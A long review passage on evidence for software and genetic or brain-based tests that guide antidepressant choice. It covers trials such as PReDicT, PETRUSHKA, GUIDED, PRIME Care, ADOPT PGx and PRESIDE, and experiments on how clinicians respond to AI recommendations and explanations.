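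The algorithm can help only if its prediction is right, the doctor acts on it, and the new treatment works better than the old one. The prediction was right 57.5% of the time. Doctors changed the medication within two weeks for 65% of the patients whose treatment the algorithm predicted would fail. Most of these changes were dose increases, and Browning and colleagues doubt that higher doses of common antidepressants work better.

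In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 48 won't respond to their first prescription. If the algorithm flags 57.5% of those 48, it finds about 28, and doctors change treatment for 18. If one in five of these changes works (an invented figure), about three or four more patients respond. The algorithm also wrongly flags about 22 of the 52 patients who would have responded, and doctors unnecessarily change treatment for 14 of them.

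A gain of this size is close to the 4-point difference in the trial. PReDicT shows that a model slightly better than guessing has little effect, even when most doctors follow it. It doesn't prove that the test is useless, because the researchers had planned for a 10-point difference, and reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take about 2,400 patients per group.

Patients in both groups filled in a symptom questionnaire every week, and both groups had higher response rates than the researchers expected. In *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, Perić, Mayer and colleagues (2026) found that quality of life improved by almost exactly the same amount in the two groups, and that costs to society fell by about €2,600 per patient in each. They suggest that close monitoring may have helped everyone, which is possible, but people usually see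 a doctor when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved without the monitoring. The probability that the test was cost-effective was between 46% and 59% across the five countries, though it was above 80% in the UK.

Several of the researchers worked for or owned shares in the companies behind the PReDicT test, yet they published a negative main result from a trial whose protocol and analysis plan they had made public beforehand. This makes the paper more useful to a prescriber than many that report positive results.

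### Applying a trial result to one patient

The PETRUSHKA result gives a GP a good reason to use the program with patients like those in the trial, but much less reason to believe any particular recommendation. Of every 100 patients who used it, 17 stopped their drug within eight weeks, and about 27 would have stopped under usual care. To produce that net difference of about ten, the program might have helped ten patients and harmed none, or helped 15 and led five others to stop a drug when they would have continued with the doctor's own choice. The trial can't show which of these happened or which patients benefited.

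The result also applies only to the tool as the researchers tested it. Patients and clinicians used it together at the start of treatment, and patients could say which side effects they most wanted to avoid. If a clinic has a receptionist enter the data and gives the doctor a printed ranking, it leaves out the joint use and the patient's preferences, which may have produced most of the benefit. Cipriani told HCPLive that his group hopes to add genetic and imaging data. A version with those data would need its own trial, because new inputs can change which drugs rank first.

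All three trials excluded people with bipolar disorder or a history of mania, so they provide no evidence for software that ranks mood stabilisers. None of them tested a ranking of antipsychotics for schizophrenia. A psychiatrist whose hospital buys a program for either condition should ask for results from a trial in patients with that condition.

The 52-year-old man with depression and back pain could have joined the PETRUSHKA trial if he hadn't taken an antidepressant in the past four weeks. If he has already tried two antidepressants in this episode, or if his drinking amounts to an alcohol use disorder, he would not have been eligible, and the trial's figures of 17% and 27% come from people who differ from him in that respect.

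## Trials of tools that use genetic tests or brain measurements

Some tools that advise on psychiatric drugs use a genetic test, taken by cheek swab, or a brain scan. Moen (2026), in *Do genetic tests for psychiatric medication work?*, a review on an app company's website, reports that Myriad Genetics ran 537,000 of its GeneSight genetic tests in 2025 and earned $144.1 million from them. The evidence that genes affect how quickly the body clears a drug is much better than the evidence for what patients may hope, that such a test will show which antidepressant will work for them.

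### How a gene result becomes dose advice

Liver enzymes break down most antidepressants. Two of these enzymes, CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, work at very different speeds in different people because the genes for them vary. *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics* describes two important variants of the CYP2C19 gene: ∗2, which stops the enzyme from working, and ∗17, which makes it more active. Everyone has two copies of the gene. Someone with two ∗2 copies is a poor metaboliser and clears some drugs slowly, while someone with two ∗17 copies is an ultrarapid metaboliser. Most people are between these two extremes.

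The speed of clearance determines how much of the drug builds up:

average blood level = dose absorbed per day ÷ clearance

If a patient clears a drug half as fast as most people do, the usual dose gives her twice the usual blood level. Halving the dose brings the level back to normal.

Slow drug clearance seems to cause problems for some patients. The 23andMe Research Institute (2026) surveyed more than 114,000 people who had taken escitalopram, citalopram or sertraline. Depending on the drug, 25.7% to 29.7% of poor metabolisers had stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 20.2% to 21.6% of ultrarapid metabolisers. The survey relied on people's recollections, but the difference is in the direction that pharmacology predicts.

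Poor metabolisers made up about 2.3% of the participants with European ancestry and 17.8% of those with East Asian ancestry. Suppose a correct dose would keep seven in every 100 poor metabolisers from stopping their drug, which is about the middle of the range these figures allow. Testing 1,000 patients of European ancestry would then keep one or two more on their drug, and testing 1,000 of East Asian ancestry would keep about 12. Intermediate metabolisers might add a few more. So a test can be accurate and help people with unusual results, but still make very little difference to the average patient in a trial.

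### A poor metaboliser offered escitalopram

Suppose a program ranks escitalopram first for the 52-year-old man with back pain, as the Aifred model would for nearly everyone. Neither that model nor PETRUSHKA uses genetic data, but his record happens to include a CYP2C19 result. The relevant guideline is by Bousman, Stevenson and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for CYP2D6, CYP2C19, CYP2B6, SLC6A4*. CPIC is an international group that turns genetic results into prescribing advice. His physician can follow the advice one line at a time:

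- Laboratory result: two ∗2 copies of CYP2C19.
- Category: poor metaboliser.
- Advice: consider an antidepressant that CYP2C19 doesn't mainly clear. If escitalopram is still the best choice, start low, increase slowly and halve the usual maintenance dose.
- Dose: 5 mg a day where most patients would take 10 mg, or 10 mg where they would take 20 mg.

*Pharmacogenetic variations and clinical implications of actionable CYP2D6/CYP2C19 variants*, a study of patients in central India, lists this advice as "strong", CPIC's highest grade. The advice matters more often there than in Europe, because 18.5% of the patients were CYP2C19 poor metabolisers.

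The physician can question any of these lines by asking the laboratory which variants it tested, or by comparing the guideline with another authority's advice. *Pharmacogenetic Guidelines for Psychotropic Drugs* reproduces the 2023 version of a table from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In that table, the FDA limits citalopram to 20 mg a day for CYP2C19 poor metabolisers because of a risk to heart rhythm, but gives no dosing advice for escitalopram. CPIC and the FDA evidently judged the evidence on escitalopram differently, and a physician who knows this can decide how much weight to give the advice.

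If she prefers another drug, she could consider paroxetine, venlafaxine or fluvoxamine, which the UKCPA, a British association of clinical pharmacists, lists as less dependent on CYP2C19. But CYP2D6 helps clear paroxetine and venlafaxine, so she would want his CYP2D6 result too before switching him to either.

The man's other medicines can also make his genetic result misleading. Suppose he has two normal copies of the gene but takes omeprazole to protect his stomach from the ibuprofen. Omeprazole inhibits CYP2C19, so he may clear escitalopram slowly anyway. *Beyond Genotype*, a paper from October 2026, stresses that physicians have to read the guidelines in light of the patient's current drugs and condition. If he had already taken escitalopram for a year and was well without troublesome side effects, the genetic result alone would be a poor reason to change his dose.

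None of this predicts whether one drug would work better than another for this man. The guideline gives no reason to think that escitalopram at the right dose would help him less than another antidepressant.

### Panels with a private formula

Many commercial reports add a step that a physician can't check. According to Moen, GeneSight covers 14 genes, plus one that it reports for information only. A proprietary algorithm weights the results and puts each drug in a green, yellow or red category.

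If the report marks escitalopram yellow for the man, the reason could be his CYP2C19 result, in which case his physician should probably halve the dose. It could also be a variant in SLC6A4, the gene for the protein that most antidepressants act on. In that case she should ignore the colour, because CPIC reviewed SLC6A4 and another popular gene, HTR2A, and advises against using either to choose an antidepressant. Even if the report lists his variants in every gene, she can't tell how much each one contributed to the colour without the weights.

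Panels from other companies cover up to 39 genes, but most of the additional genes have no prescribing guideline. Combining many genes hasn't predicted response well. *Psychiatric pharmacogenomics*, a 2026 review, describes a German study of about 2,200 patients with depression. Scores that added up the effects of many common variants were associated with the risk of psychiatric illness and with early changes of medication, but not with response to antidepressants.

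A report's advice can also depend on its date. CPIC's 2015 guideline linked sertraline only to the gene CYP2C19, and the April 2023 update added CYP2B6. *Comparing commercial pharmacogenetic testing results and recommendations for antidepressants* points out that companies have no standard deadline for adopting such changes. Two reports on the same patient, a few months apart, could therefore give different advice about sertraline. A physician can find out why if the reports follow a public guideline, but has to ask the company if they use a private formula.

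### GUIDED and PRIME Care

Four large trials have tested whether patients do better when their prescriber gets a gene-based report. GUIDED appeared in 2019. Oslin, Lynch and colleagues (2022) ran PRIME Care with 676 clinicians in the US health system for veterans. *Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression* (Blake, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the ADOPT PGx trial. *The PRESIDE (PhaRmacogEnomicS In DEpression) Trial* (Saya, Chondros and colleagues) describes an Australian trial.

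| Trial | Patients in the main analysis | Source of the advice | Main symptom result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDED | 1,167 | GeneSight's private formula | Symptoms fell by 27.2% with the report and 24.4% without it by week 8 (P = 0.107) |
| PRIME Care | 1,944 | A commercial panel | Odds of remission over 24 weeks were 1.28 times as high with the report |
| ADOPT PGx | 692 | Public rules from CPIC and the FDA | Depression score fell by 4.3 points with the report and 4.0 without it by month 3 (P = 0.68) |
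| PRESIDE | 552 | A report based on CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 | PHQ-9 fell by 3.45 points with the report and 4.63 without it by week 12 (P = 0.036) |

GUIDED missed its main goal, but companies and researchers still cite its secondary results. With the report, 26.0% of patients responded and 15.3% reached remission, compared with 19.9% and 10.1% without it. These differences are large enough to matter if they are real. But they aren't separate evidence, because they come from the same Hamilton scores whose average change hardly differed between the groups. The main analysis also leaves out about a quarter of the 1,541 patients enrolled, and several of the researchers worked for the company.

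The patients and the raters in GUIDED didn't know who had received the report, but the prescribers did. A prescriber who trusts the report may follow the patient up sooner or sound more confident about the drug, and either could help the patient.

PsyPost's *Genetic testing might help doctors avoid antidepressants with negative interactions* explains that both groups in the PRIME Care trial took a genetic test, but clinicians didn't see the control patients' results for 24 weeks. Clinicians who had the results prescribed fewer drugs that the test had flagged. Their patients' remission rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher over the whole period, but 1.5 points higher at week 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45). An appraisal published by the American Academy of Family Physicians notes that the difference was significant at weeks 8 and 12 but not at weeks 4,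 18 or 24, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

PRIME Care's results are more discouraging for the use of genetic panels than GUIDED's, because prescribers changed what they prescribed but patients barely benefited. Avoiding the flagged drugs apparently doesn't help the average patient much.

Hain, Del Tredici and colleagues, most of them at Myriad Genetics, later analyzed the same trial in *Persistent benefit of pharmacogenomic testing on initial remission and response rates* (2025). They measured the time until each patient's first remission, and found that patients with the report got better sooner and that the advantage lasted for all 24 weeks. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, because a patient who recovers in week 8 and relapses in week 16 counts as a success in this analysis but not in a count of who is well at week 24. For a patient deciding whether to pay for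 a test, being well at week 24 probably matters more than recovering sooner, though a few extra weeks of feeling well are worth something.

### ADOPT PGx

Critics objected to the private formulas used in earlier trials. Vanderbilt Health, which helped to lead ADOPT PGx, says the trial used public guidance from the FDA and CPIC instead. A private formula therefore could not explain any failure of the advice.

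Blake and colleagues randomised 1,460 patients, including 221 children, to either gene-guided SSRI prescribing or usual care. Prescribers in the gene-guided group received electronic alerts, a note with the results and recommendations, and advice from a pharmacist, all of which they were free to ignore.

The main analysis covers only the 692 patients whose genes gave a reason to change the drug or the dose. This was sensible because the advice for the other 768 would have been to prescribe as usual, so including them would have diluted any effect. The researchers stored the control patients' DNA and tested it after six months, which let them identify the same kind of patient in both groups while keeping the benefit of randomisation.

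After three months, the groups had nearly the same depression scores and side effects. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the largest plausible advantage of gene-guided prescribing is about 1.5 points on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation in the general population. A worthwhile average benefit at three months is therefore unlikely.

The result was better at six months, when 48.3% of the gene-guided group (153 of 317) and 39.4% of the usual-care group (122 of 310) were in remission (P = 0.02). Missing scores can't easily explain the difference. If everyone without a six-month score is counted as not in remission, the rates are 44% and 36%, and P is still about 0.04.

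Another reason for doubt is that remission at six months was a secondary outcome. The researchers planned to measure it on two questionnaires, but their abstract gives the result for only one. Patients also rated their own depression, and the registry entry in Veeva's *A Depression and Opioid Pragmatic Trial in Pharmacogenetics Depression Trial* describes the trial as open label, meaning that nobody concealed who was in which group.

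The timing is also hard to explain. If the right dose helps mainly by reducing side effects, the gene-guided group should have had fewer of them at three months, and it didn't. The benefit in PRIME Care appeared at 8 and 12 weeks and had faded by 24 weeks, whereas in ADOPT PGx it appeared at six months but not at three. A real effect could follow a different course in different groups of patients, and 87% of those in ADOPT PGx's main analysis were already taking medication at the start, so changes may have come slowly. But chance would also tend to produce opposite patterns. Blake and colleagues call for longer studies, which seems right.

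### PRESIDE and its blinded prescribers

PRESIDE was smaller than the other three trials, but it avoided a problem that weakens them, which is that a doctor's enthusiasm for genetics can affect the result. Every GP received a prescribing report, based on the patient's genes for half the patients and on the Australian Therapeutic Guidelines for the rest. According to the registry entry, ANZCTR's *The PRESIDE (PhaRmacogEnomicS In Depression) Trial*, the reports gave a recommendation without listing any gene variants, so the GP couldn't tell which kind she had.

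Patients whose GPs had the guideline report did slightly better. After adjustment, their PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.90 points more (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.75), and their remission rate was 7.2 percentage points higher. Side effects and adherence were about the same.

The difference is small and only just significant, so it doesn't establish that genetic reports harm patients. *Test genéticos para recetar antidepresivos* (2026), a Spanish news report from Redacción Médica, also overstates the result by saying in its headline that the study demolishes the tests' effectiveness. The trial shows that routine testing of everyone with moderate or severe depression in general practice is unlikely to help. Bousman, who led the CPIC guideline, was among the PRESIDE researchers, so hostility to the field can't explain the finding.

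Blinding kept the GPs in PRESIDE from seeing the basis of a recommendation, which a careful physician would use. A GP who can see that a recommendation rests on slow CYP2C19 clearance, for example, can check it against the patient's use of omeprazole. A report that shows its basis might work better, but nobody has tested this with blinded prescribers, and such a trial would be difficult to run.

Pooled results look more favourable. *Precision medicine decision-making under pharmacogenomics in nursing* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials in which remission was 37% more likely with gene-guided care. At that rate, a remission rate of 10% would rise to about 14%. Most of the pooled benefits shrank or lost significance when the analysis included only the trials with less risk of bias. Gene-guided patients were also not significantly less likely to stop treatment, even though the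 strongest claim for the test is about side effects.

### Advice from regulators and professional bodies

In 2018 the FDA warned patients and doctors about tests that claim to identify the best antidepressant. It said the relationship between DNA variations and the effectiveness of these drugs "has never been established", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *These genetic tests are being used to guide depression treatment* (2023). The agency's table of gene–drug associations doesn't conflict with this. Its limits of 20 mg of citalopram for poor metabolisers and 10 mg of vortioxetine for people who lack working CYP2D6 are advice about safe doses, not evidence that another drug would work better.

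CPIC writes mainly for physicians who already have a test result, and takes no position on whether to order a test. Moen reports that an American Psychiatric Association task force found too little evidence for widespread use of the tests, but said they may help in some situations, particularly to predict side effects. Australian pathologists have gone further towards routine testing. *Pharmacogenomic-Guided Prescribing for Treatment-Resistant Mental Health Conditions in Australian Primary Care* notes that their Royal College issued national testing guidelines for 35 common drugs in 2024.

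Michael Thase, a psychiatrist who worked on GUIDED, takes a similar middle position in Psychiatric Times' *When Is Pharmacogenomic Testing Worth the Cost in Treatment-Resistant Depression?*. He sees little benefit in testing unselected patients. He says that 20% to 40% of patients who have already tried one or two antidepressants without success have a result worth acting on, nearly always in an enzyme gene, and that such results more often show which drugs to avoid than which to pick. He thinks $25 to $50 might be a reasonable price. A $1,200 test costs as much as treating three to five primary care patients through an episode of depression.

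The most widely supported genetic test in psychiatry is for carbamazepine, a mood stabiliser that some physicians prescribe for bipolar disorder. It detects certain variants of an immune gene that greatly increase the risk of a rare and sometimes fatal skin reaction to the drug. The test works well because the reaction is severe, the gene has a large effect, and the physician can simply prescribe something else. None of these conditions holds when a gene panel is used to predict remission on sertraline.

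### A study that matched drugs to brain measurements

Brain-based tools are much further from clinical use. Technology Networks' *Biomarkers May Guide Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Mental Health*, led by Diego Pizzagalli of the University of California, Irvine. His team used data from EMBARC, the earlier trial of sertraline and placebo, to build algorithms that predict response to sertraline and to bupropion. The inputs included brain connectivity from functional MRI, tests of reward sensitivity and cognitive control, depression severity, personality and employment.

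The researchers then used the algorithms to assign new patients one of the two drugs, giving some the drug that matched their markers and deliberately giving others the drug that didn't. Of the patients with favourable markers for both drugs, 71.4% responded, compared with 42.8% of those with favourable markers for neither. Matched patients did not do significantly better than mismatched ones.

The press release leads with the comparison of 71.4% and 42.8%, and says that using markers to guide the choice of treatment "boosted response rates by nearly 67 percent". The comparison can't show this, because it is between different kinds of patients and so tests only prognostic prediction. If 71% of employed patients and 43% of unemployed patients responded whichever drug they took, an algorithm that treated having a job as a favourable marker for both drugs would produce almost exactly the published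 figures.

To test the choice of drug, researchers have to compare similar patients who got different drugs, so the trial compared matched and mismatched groups. If the algorithms correctly identify which patients need sertraline and which need bupropion, the matched patients should do better. The press release attributes the lack of a significant difference to the small sample. That may be correct, but the result is equally consistent with the algorithms not helping to choose a drug.

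The final analyses included fewer than 50 patients, so even the main reported difference is uncertain. If each of the two groups had 21 patients, about the most a study of this size could have, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 12% of the time.

The test of drug choice had even fewer patients, because only those with a favourable marker for exactly one drug can show whether matching works. Patients with favourable markers for both drugs match whichever one they get, and patients with favourable markers for neither can't be matched. If 60% of patients with one favourable marker responded to the matching drug and 45% to the other, researchers would need about 170 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and all 340 would need a functional MRI scan first.

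## Experiments on how clinicians use recommendations and explanations

A physician who ignores a good recommendation gives her patient no benefit from the software, and following a bad one may leave him worse off than he would have been without the software. Many developers show an explanation beside each recommendation to help physicians tell good advice from bad, but in experiments, explanations have done this much less reliably than developers hoped.

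### What an explanation can consist of

The most direct explanation is the model itself, if it is short enough to read. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* gives the example of a linear formula with one or two inputs, where anyone can see how the inputs produce the prediction. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* (Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer model that a clinician can still follow, because it turns answers into scores and scores into a prediction. A readable model can mislead people who take its numbers for causes. If a formula subtracts points for sleeping pills, stopping the pills won't necessarily help, because the formula may only reflect that people who take them sleep badly.

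Developers often use feature attribution to explain models that nobody can read. A common version calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, for example, uses them to show how much each fact about a hospital patient contributed to a forecast of the care that patient will need. The method starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's facts one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. These amounts can depend on the order in which the facts are added, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

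Suppose a model's average forecast of remission is 35%. Given only that a patient is severely depressed, the forecast is 28%. Given only that she is anxious, it is 34%, and given both, it is 25%. If severity is added first, it lowers the forecast by 7 points, and anxiety then lowers it by 3. In the opposite order, anxiety lowers it by 1 point and severity by 9. Averaged over the two orders, severity lowers the forecast by 8 points and anxiety by 2.

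These numbers depend on the comparison group. In a hospital where every patient is severely depressed, the average forecast would already be low, so severity would contribute almost nothing. When two inputs usually occur together, such as hopelessness and suicidal thoughts, the method may split the credit between them so that neither looks important. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* also warns that a ranking of inputs from a small sample may change with the sample, and that the ranking describes the model, not the biology.

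A counterfactual explanation shows what would change the ranking, for example that sertraline would rank first if the patient slept well. The software finds it by searching for a small change in the inputs that has this effect. This could help the physician check a doubtful fact. If one point on a sleep question reverses the order of two drugs, the physician should probably ask about sleep again. But several different changes may reverse the order, and the program may show only one of them. It may also show an impossible change, such as the patient being ten years younger.

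A program can also show how past patients similar to the current one did on each drug. The result depends on what counts as similar, and the number of similar patients soon gets small. If 10 of 25 similar patients remitted on one drug and 13 of 25 on another, the rates are 40% and 52%, but chance could easily produce that gap. If the patients come from ordinary health records, confounding by indication also affects the comparison.

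Finally, a program can cite a trial or a guideline. This helps because the physician can look it up, but the cited source may not have affected the ranking. For example, a neural network trained on patient records doesn't use papers to rank drugs. If its developer attaches a trial to the recommendation, the trial is evidence for the drug that is separate from how the network ranked it.

### Explaining the choice between two drugs

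Feature attribution has another problem when a physician is choosing which drug to prescribe. Suppose the patient in the example also has a job, which adds 3 points. Her forecast on drug A is then 35 − 8 + 3 − 2 = 28%. On drug B the contributions are the same, plus 1 point for the drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remission | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Severe depression | −8 | −8 | 0 |
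| Employed | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Anxious | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Forecast | 28% | 29% | +1 |

The program ranks drug B first and shows a bar chart of how much each factor contributed to its forecast for that drug. The longest bar is for severe depression. The chart correctly shows why this patient's outlook is poor, but it doesn't show why drug B ranks above drug A, because the chart for drug A has the same bars. The layout of the screen encourages a physician to misread the chart as the reason for choosing B.

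The physician needs the last column, which shows that the model gives drug B one extra point for every patient and that nothing about this patient affected the order. One point is also less than the typical gap between predicted and observed remission rates in the Aifred model's own test (3.4 points). She can reasonably treat the drugs as tied and choose between them based on side effects.

The column would look different if the recommendation depended on something specific to her. If anxiety lowered the forecast by 6 points on drug A but only 1 point on drug B, the forecasts would be 24% and 30%, and anxiety would account for 5 of the 6 points between them. The physician could then check whether the patient is anxious and whether anxious patients have done better on B in any trial.

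Aifred's lists of influential answers may have this fault too. If most of the influence is prognostic, the lists for the ten treatments will look much alike. Attribution charts for PETRUSHKA's symptom forecasts would also look alike, because most of their inputs are prognostic. Developers could fix this fairly easily by subtracting one treatment's Shapley contributions from another's. This works because Shapley contributions add up, as long as both treatments' forecasts use the same comparison group.

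### Following wrong advice

Researchers first identified automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found it in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

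In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied how 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, chose among antidepressants, several of which may suit the same patient. Each clinician worked through 17 short cases of depression in which one SSRI had already failed. Five cases came without advice. The other 12 came with a top recommendation and a list of five drugs, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of a machine-learning model. A third of the top recommendations were poor, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

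Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 drugs for each case as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with an uninformative statement that the model used diagnosis codes, with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for insomnia.

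| What the clinician saw | Average score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) |
| Wrong recommendation, all explanations together | 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322) |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Wrong, empty explanation | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Wrong, four facts from the history | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
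| Wrong, prescribing rules | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores by 0.058, while correct advice raised them by 0.027, an increase that could be chance. The researchers chose to make about one recommendation in three wrong. At that rate, effects of this size cancel out, and clinicians scored the same overall with advice as without it. A program that was wrong one time in ten might have helped slightly.

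Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with four facts from the patient's history, the explanation most like feature attribution. They scored significantly lower than they did without any advice. The effect of the explanation itself is measured by comparing this score with the score for wrong advice that had no explanation, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. The explanations clearly failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but it is uncertain whether they made the advice more harmful.

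The sample may also be a problem. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days through social media and word of mouth, and gave each a $20 gift card. Forty-five of the 220 called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning. Four years later, Kim, Ryan and colleagues asked 420 American primary care physicians a similar question for *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), and only three gave that answer. The 2019 sample may have been unusual, or some participants may have clicked through the cases carelessly. Carelessness would help explain why participants without advice scored worse on average than they would have by choosing a "fair" drug every time.

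### Explanations of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice an obvious fault in a model. About 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants judged how likely it was that patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

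Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The explanations were images showing which features the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some clearly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a good reason to ignore the prediction, but most participants either didn't notice it or didn't realise what it meant.

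Later work has not settled whether explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This tally is crude because it gives small and large studies equal weight, but the results would look more consistent if explanations reliably helped. The review is only indirectly about prescribing. Just three of the 45 studies involved drug prescriptions, and two took place in real clinics.

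The results conflict most when the advice is wrong. In some of the studies, explaining wrong advice made clinicians trust the system less, which is what developers want. In three others, it made them more likely to follow the advice. The effect may depend on the content of the explanation and on the clinician's ability to judge it.

Often the prediction itself has most of the effect. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI suggestion moved the fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on average, and a suggestion with feature attribution moved it by 85. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy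 rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then to 88.5% with an explanation, a further gain that chance could explain. (The written reasoning of language models may do no better: in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, it did not reduce the effect of a biased answer.)

### Recent experiments with psychiatrists

Psychiatrists can recognise bad advice when asked to judge it. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents four notes about a fictional patient with depression, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Half the participants were told that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and half that the patient's own psychiatrist had. On a five-point scale, correct recommendations scored 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the psychiatrist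 label. Wrong recommendations scored 1.75 and 1.86 respectively, so participants rated them poorly under either label.

In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians found wrong recommendations nearly as helpful as correct ones (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5). The errors in the Canadian study by Maslej and colleagues were probably easier to see. One recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was working, which takes less thought to reject than a drug that is merely a poor choice for a patient with heart disease. The Canadian study also measured only opinions of the advice, so it can't show what the psychiatrists would have prescribed.

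van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, looked at whether psychiatrists know when to change their minds. Twelve psychiatrists and 12 residents read descriptions of real patients with a first episode of psychosis and forecast whether each would be in remission after ten weeks. There were 66 patients, and each participant assessed 22. After making a forecast, participants saw a model's forecast and how certain it was, without any explanation, and could revise their own.

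| Share of forecasts that were correct | Psychiatrists alone | After seeing the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission of symptoms | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Good everyday functioning | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the last row's figures for the psychiatrists and the model.)

The participants changed about a quarter of their forecasts, and about as many changes were in the wrong direction as in the right one. Individuals changed between none and 77% of their forecasts. The lack of improvement is unsurprising for symptoms, because the model predicted them no better than chance. For functioning, the model was somewhat more accurate than the participants, but their forecasts still did not improve. Averaging each psychiatrist's forecast with the model's would have given an accuracy of 0.79.

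Van Dee and colleagues suggest that the model may help with difficult cases, because it did better than the psychiatrists on patients for whom at most three of the eight assessors had made a correct forecast (P = 0.06). This is weak evidence, because the psychiatrists were by definition right at most 37.5% of the time in those cases, and a coin toss would also have done better. The researchers also found nothing that would let a psychiatrist recognise these patients in advance.

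A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have physicians commit to their own judgment before they see the software's. This may limit blind agreement, but the psychiatrists in this experiment did it and still couldn't tell when to revise their judgment.

A small study tested who should decide how much each outcome counts when software ranks antidepressants. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) collected data in 2022 from 22 physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists. For three fictional patients, a prototype showed made-up probabilities of remission, weight gain, sexual problems and fatigue on five drugs. For one patient, a woman worried about sexual problems and weight gain, sertraline had a 46% chance of remission and a 25% risk of sexual problems, compared with 39% and 5% for bupropion. Physicians saw the probabilities alone,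 a ranking with weights set by three senior psychiatrists, or a ranking with weights they could adjust themselves.

They rated the adjustable version most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for fixed weights and 3.27 for probabilities alone. In both ranked versions, a stacked bar showed how much each outcome contributed to a drug's score. Unlike the attribution chart in the earlier example, these bars show why the drugs are ranked in that order. A physician can see that a drug ranks lower because of weight gain, and can ask the patient whether that matters.

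Kleinerman and colleagues also report that physicians changed their first choice of drug most often with adjustable weights, in 33.3% of cases, compared with 26.3% with probabilities alone and 15.8% with fixed weights. The recorded numbers of choices imply that these percentages are 6 of 18, 5 of 19 and 3 of 19, so a few physicians account for the whole difference. The study didn't measure whether the new choices were better. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Aifred Health, which has an interest in how such software is perceived.

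### The argument that explanations cannot justify a decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated many of these results in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, show how a model reaches its decisions or protect the patient from bias, as people hope they will.

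In the attribution example, the physician can see from the chart that anxiety took 2 points off the forecast, but not whether it should have taken off 2, 0 or 10. If she finds 2 plausible, she is relying on what she already believed about anxiety and depression, and the chart has added no evidence that the forecast is correct.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic and colleagues, 2021) argues that explaining a black-box model usually requires a second model, built afterwards to approximate the first one's output. The second model's reasons may therefore not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

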